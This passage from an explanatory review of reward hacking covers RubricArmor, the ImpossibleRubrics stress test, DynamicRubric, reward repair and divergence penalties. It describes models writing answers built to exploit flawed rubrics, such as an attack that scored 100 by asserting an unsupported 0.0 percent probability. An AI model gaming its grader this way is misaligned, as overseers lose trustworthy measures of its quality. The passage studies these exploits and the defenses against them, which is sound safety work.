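The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checked only for the capital of France and gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia, a mistake the repaired rubric caught.

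Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from public collections. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the strongest rival method. When the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7 percent.

They then trained three small policies with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised the smallest policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, while the strongest competing method raised it to 22.8 percent.

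This is good evidence for better rubrics but only indirect evidence of less exploitation. The answer pairs didn't come from a search for high scores, so the first test is another agreement study on ordinary outputs. The training runs were also short, with fewer than 50 updates, whereas quality in the dropout experiment peaked after about 200. The same language model served as attacker, judge and repairer, so any flaw it couldn't detect would have stayed in the rubric.

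### A stress test for generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics reward honest answers when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Eleven language models each wrote a rubric from a question and a set of documents. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible, and another model scored it alongside an honest one. The rubric counted as exploited if Claude's answer scored at least as well as the honest one even though an LLM "oracle" found that Claude's answer broke the task's rules on which claims the evidence allows.

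In one task, the documents reported no trials on whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the question required an exact probability. The rubric gave full credit on one criterion for 0.0 percent, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The attack scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Attacks exploited 8 to 26 percent of each model's rubrics on 150 such tasks, and 36 to 98 percent on 45 especially difficult ones. On the difficult tasks, no attack succeeded against rubrics that followed the rules on permitted claims, so robust rubrics were possible, although their writers had information that the eleven models lacked.

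Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. The rate on the difficult tasks fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would readily explain, and even that is doubtful after correcting for three tests.

The rates also depend heavily on the oracle. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the exploitation rate was 33.3 percent with Opus 5 as the oracle, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. In a separate check, a person had agreed with the oracle on 38 of 40 answers (kappa 0.89), but even that level of agreement did not settle how often the rubrics failed.

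### Changing the grader during training

A rubric written before training can also stop distinguishing between answers as the policy improves. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system in which a generator model reads each set of answers from the current policy and writes new yes-or-no criteria that separate them. A second model, which never changes, applies the criteria.

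The generator is also trained, using two rewards. The first is highest when half the answers meet a criterion and half don't. That alone could favour irrelevant differences, so the second depends on whether the criteria also put a separate list of already ranked answers in the right order.

Training this way raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.5 to 67.1 percent, compared with 58.5 percent using fixed rubrics from a much larger model. Results on maths, science and coding tasks also improved, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to please LLM judges. In a further round of training, a generator updated on the policy's current answers worked better than one fitted to its earlier answers. The researchers did not track the gap between the training score and an independent grader's score, so the gains don't show how much exploitation remained.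 The policy could still exploit mistakes by the model that applies the criteria.

An agreement study of a grader's first version does not validate a grader that changes during training, because the study tested neither the criteria written later nor the updated model that writes them. Scores also stop being comparable over time. The same answer might get 0.8 in a set of weak answers and 0.4 in a set of strong ones, so the average score can stay flat while the policy improves.

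Each new version therefore needs its own test, just as a retuned judge does, and the ranked answers that trained the generator can't serve as that test. Scoring every checkpoint with an unchanged reference grader also helps, because it measures progress on the same scale throughout. Rubric dropout is less of a problem here, since the full rubric stays the same and the judge still marks every criterion.

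People can also help correct the grader. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training a policy on a hand-written reward, asking people to compare its behaviour with that of a trusted older policy, and learning a correction to the reward from their choices. The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that people reject, and the cycle repeats. In control tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed fewer comparisons. However, a program simulated the human choices using the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make systematic mistakes.

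### Limiting how far the policy can move

Developers can also leave the grader alone and penalize the policy for departing from the original model. Most language-model training uses a KL penalty:

objective = average score − β × KL

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original. Stopping training early had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it needs a signal for when to stop, such as a held-out grader or the self-internalization gap.

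A KL penalty can be too weak to discourage a rare exploit. Suppose the original model gives an answer that exploits the grader once in a million times, and the policy learns to give it 10 percent of the time. The KL divergence is only 1.06, about the same as for best-of-7 sampling. But the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, compared with 2.8 for best-of-7. A chi-squared penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, therefore discourages such exploits much more strongly.

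Liu and colleagues go further and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the grader's score on ordinary outputs. With gains in standard deviations, the policy maximizes:

guaranteed gain in quality = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain in the grader's score. In best-of-n with normally distributed scores and r = 0.8, the guaranteed improvement in quality peaks at 0.54 standard deviations, at about n = 5. If the grader's errors were harmless normal noise, best-of-100 would improve quality by about 2.0 standard deviations. Choosing n to maximize the guarantee can therefore give up most of the possible improvement.

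Across traffic control, insulin dosing and other tasks, the method achieved better worst-case results than the chi-squared penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. The method optimizes the worst case, so that advantage is unsurprising. A more informative test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The method's policies generally scored higher, and their scores varied less. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case result.

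An agreement study can supply an estimate of r, but Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the best value. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The guarantee also fails for behaviour that the original policy never shows. The researchers excluded such cases from the reported rewards and listed their frequency separately, so the rewards leave out some of the riskiest behaviour.

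### What each measure needs and which errors it addresses

| Measure | What it needs | Errors it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out second grader | A different, preferably stronger model | The training grader's mistakes | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Averaged graders | Several graders at every training step | Mistakes that only some graders make | Shared mistakes |
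| Rubric dropout | Access to training and a long rubric | Tricks that satisfy only a few criteria | Missing criteria |
| RubricArmor | Repeated model calls before training | Missing or vague criteria | Flaws that its own models overlook |
| DynamicRubric | Access to training and a set of ranked answers | Criteria that no longer separate answers | Mistakes in applying the criteria |
| Reward repair | Human comparisons of the policy's behaviour | Behaviour that the reward overrates | Mistakes by the people comparing |
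| KL or chi-squared penalty, or the robust method | Access to training and, for the robust method, an estimate of r | Errors on outputs far from the original model's | Errors on ordinary outputs |
| Early stopping | Regular checks by a held-out grader or people | Any decline that the checks can detect | Errors that the checks share with the grader |

None of these measures corrects the errors raters make when the policy's outputs mislead them. Penalties and early stopping may limit the damage by keeping outputs closer to those that people can judge well. Reward repair could increase the damage, because each round would train the grader on the raters' latest mistakes.
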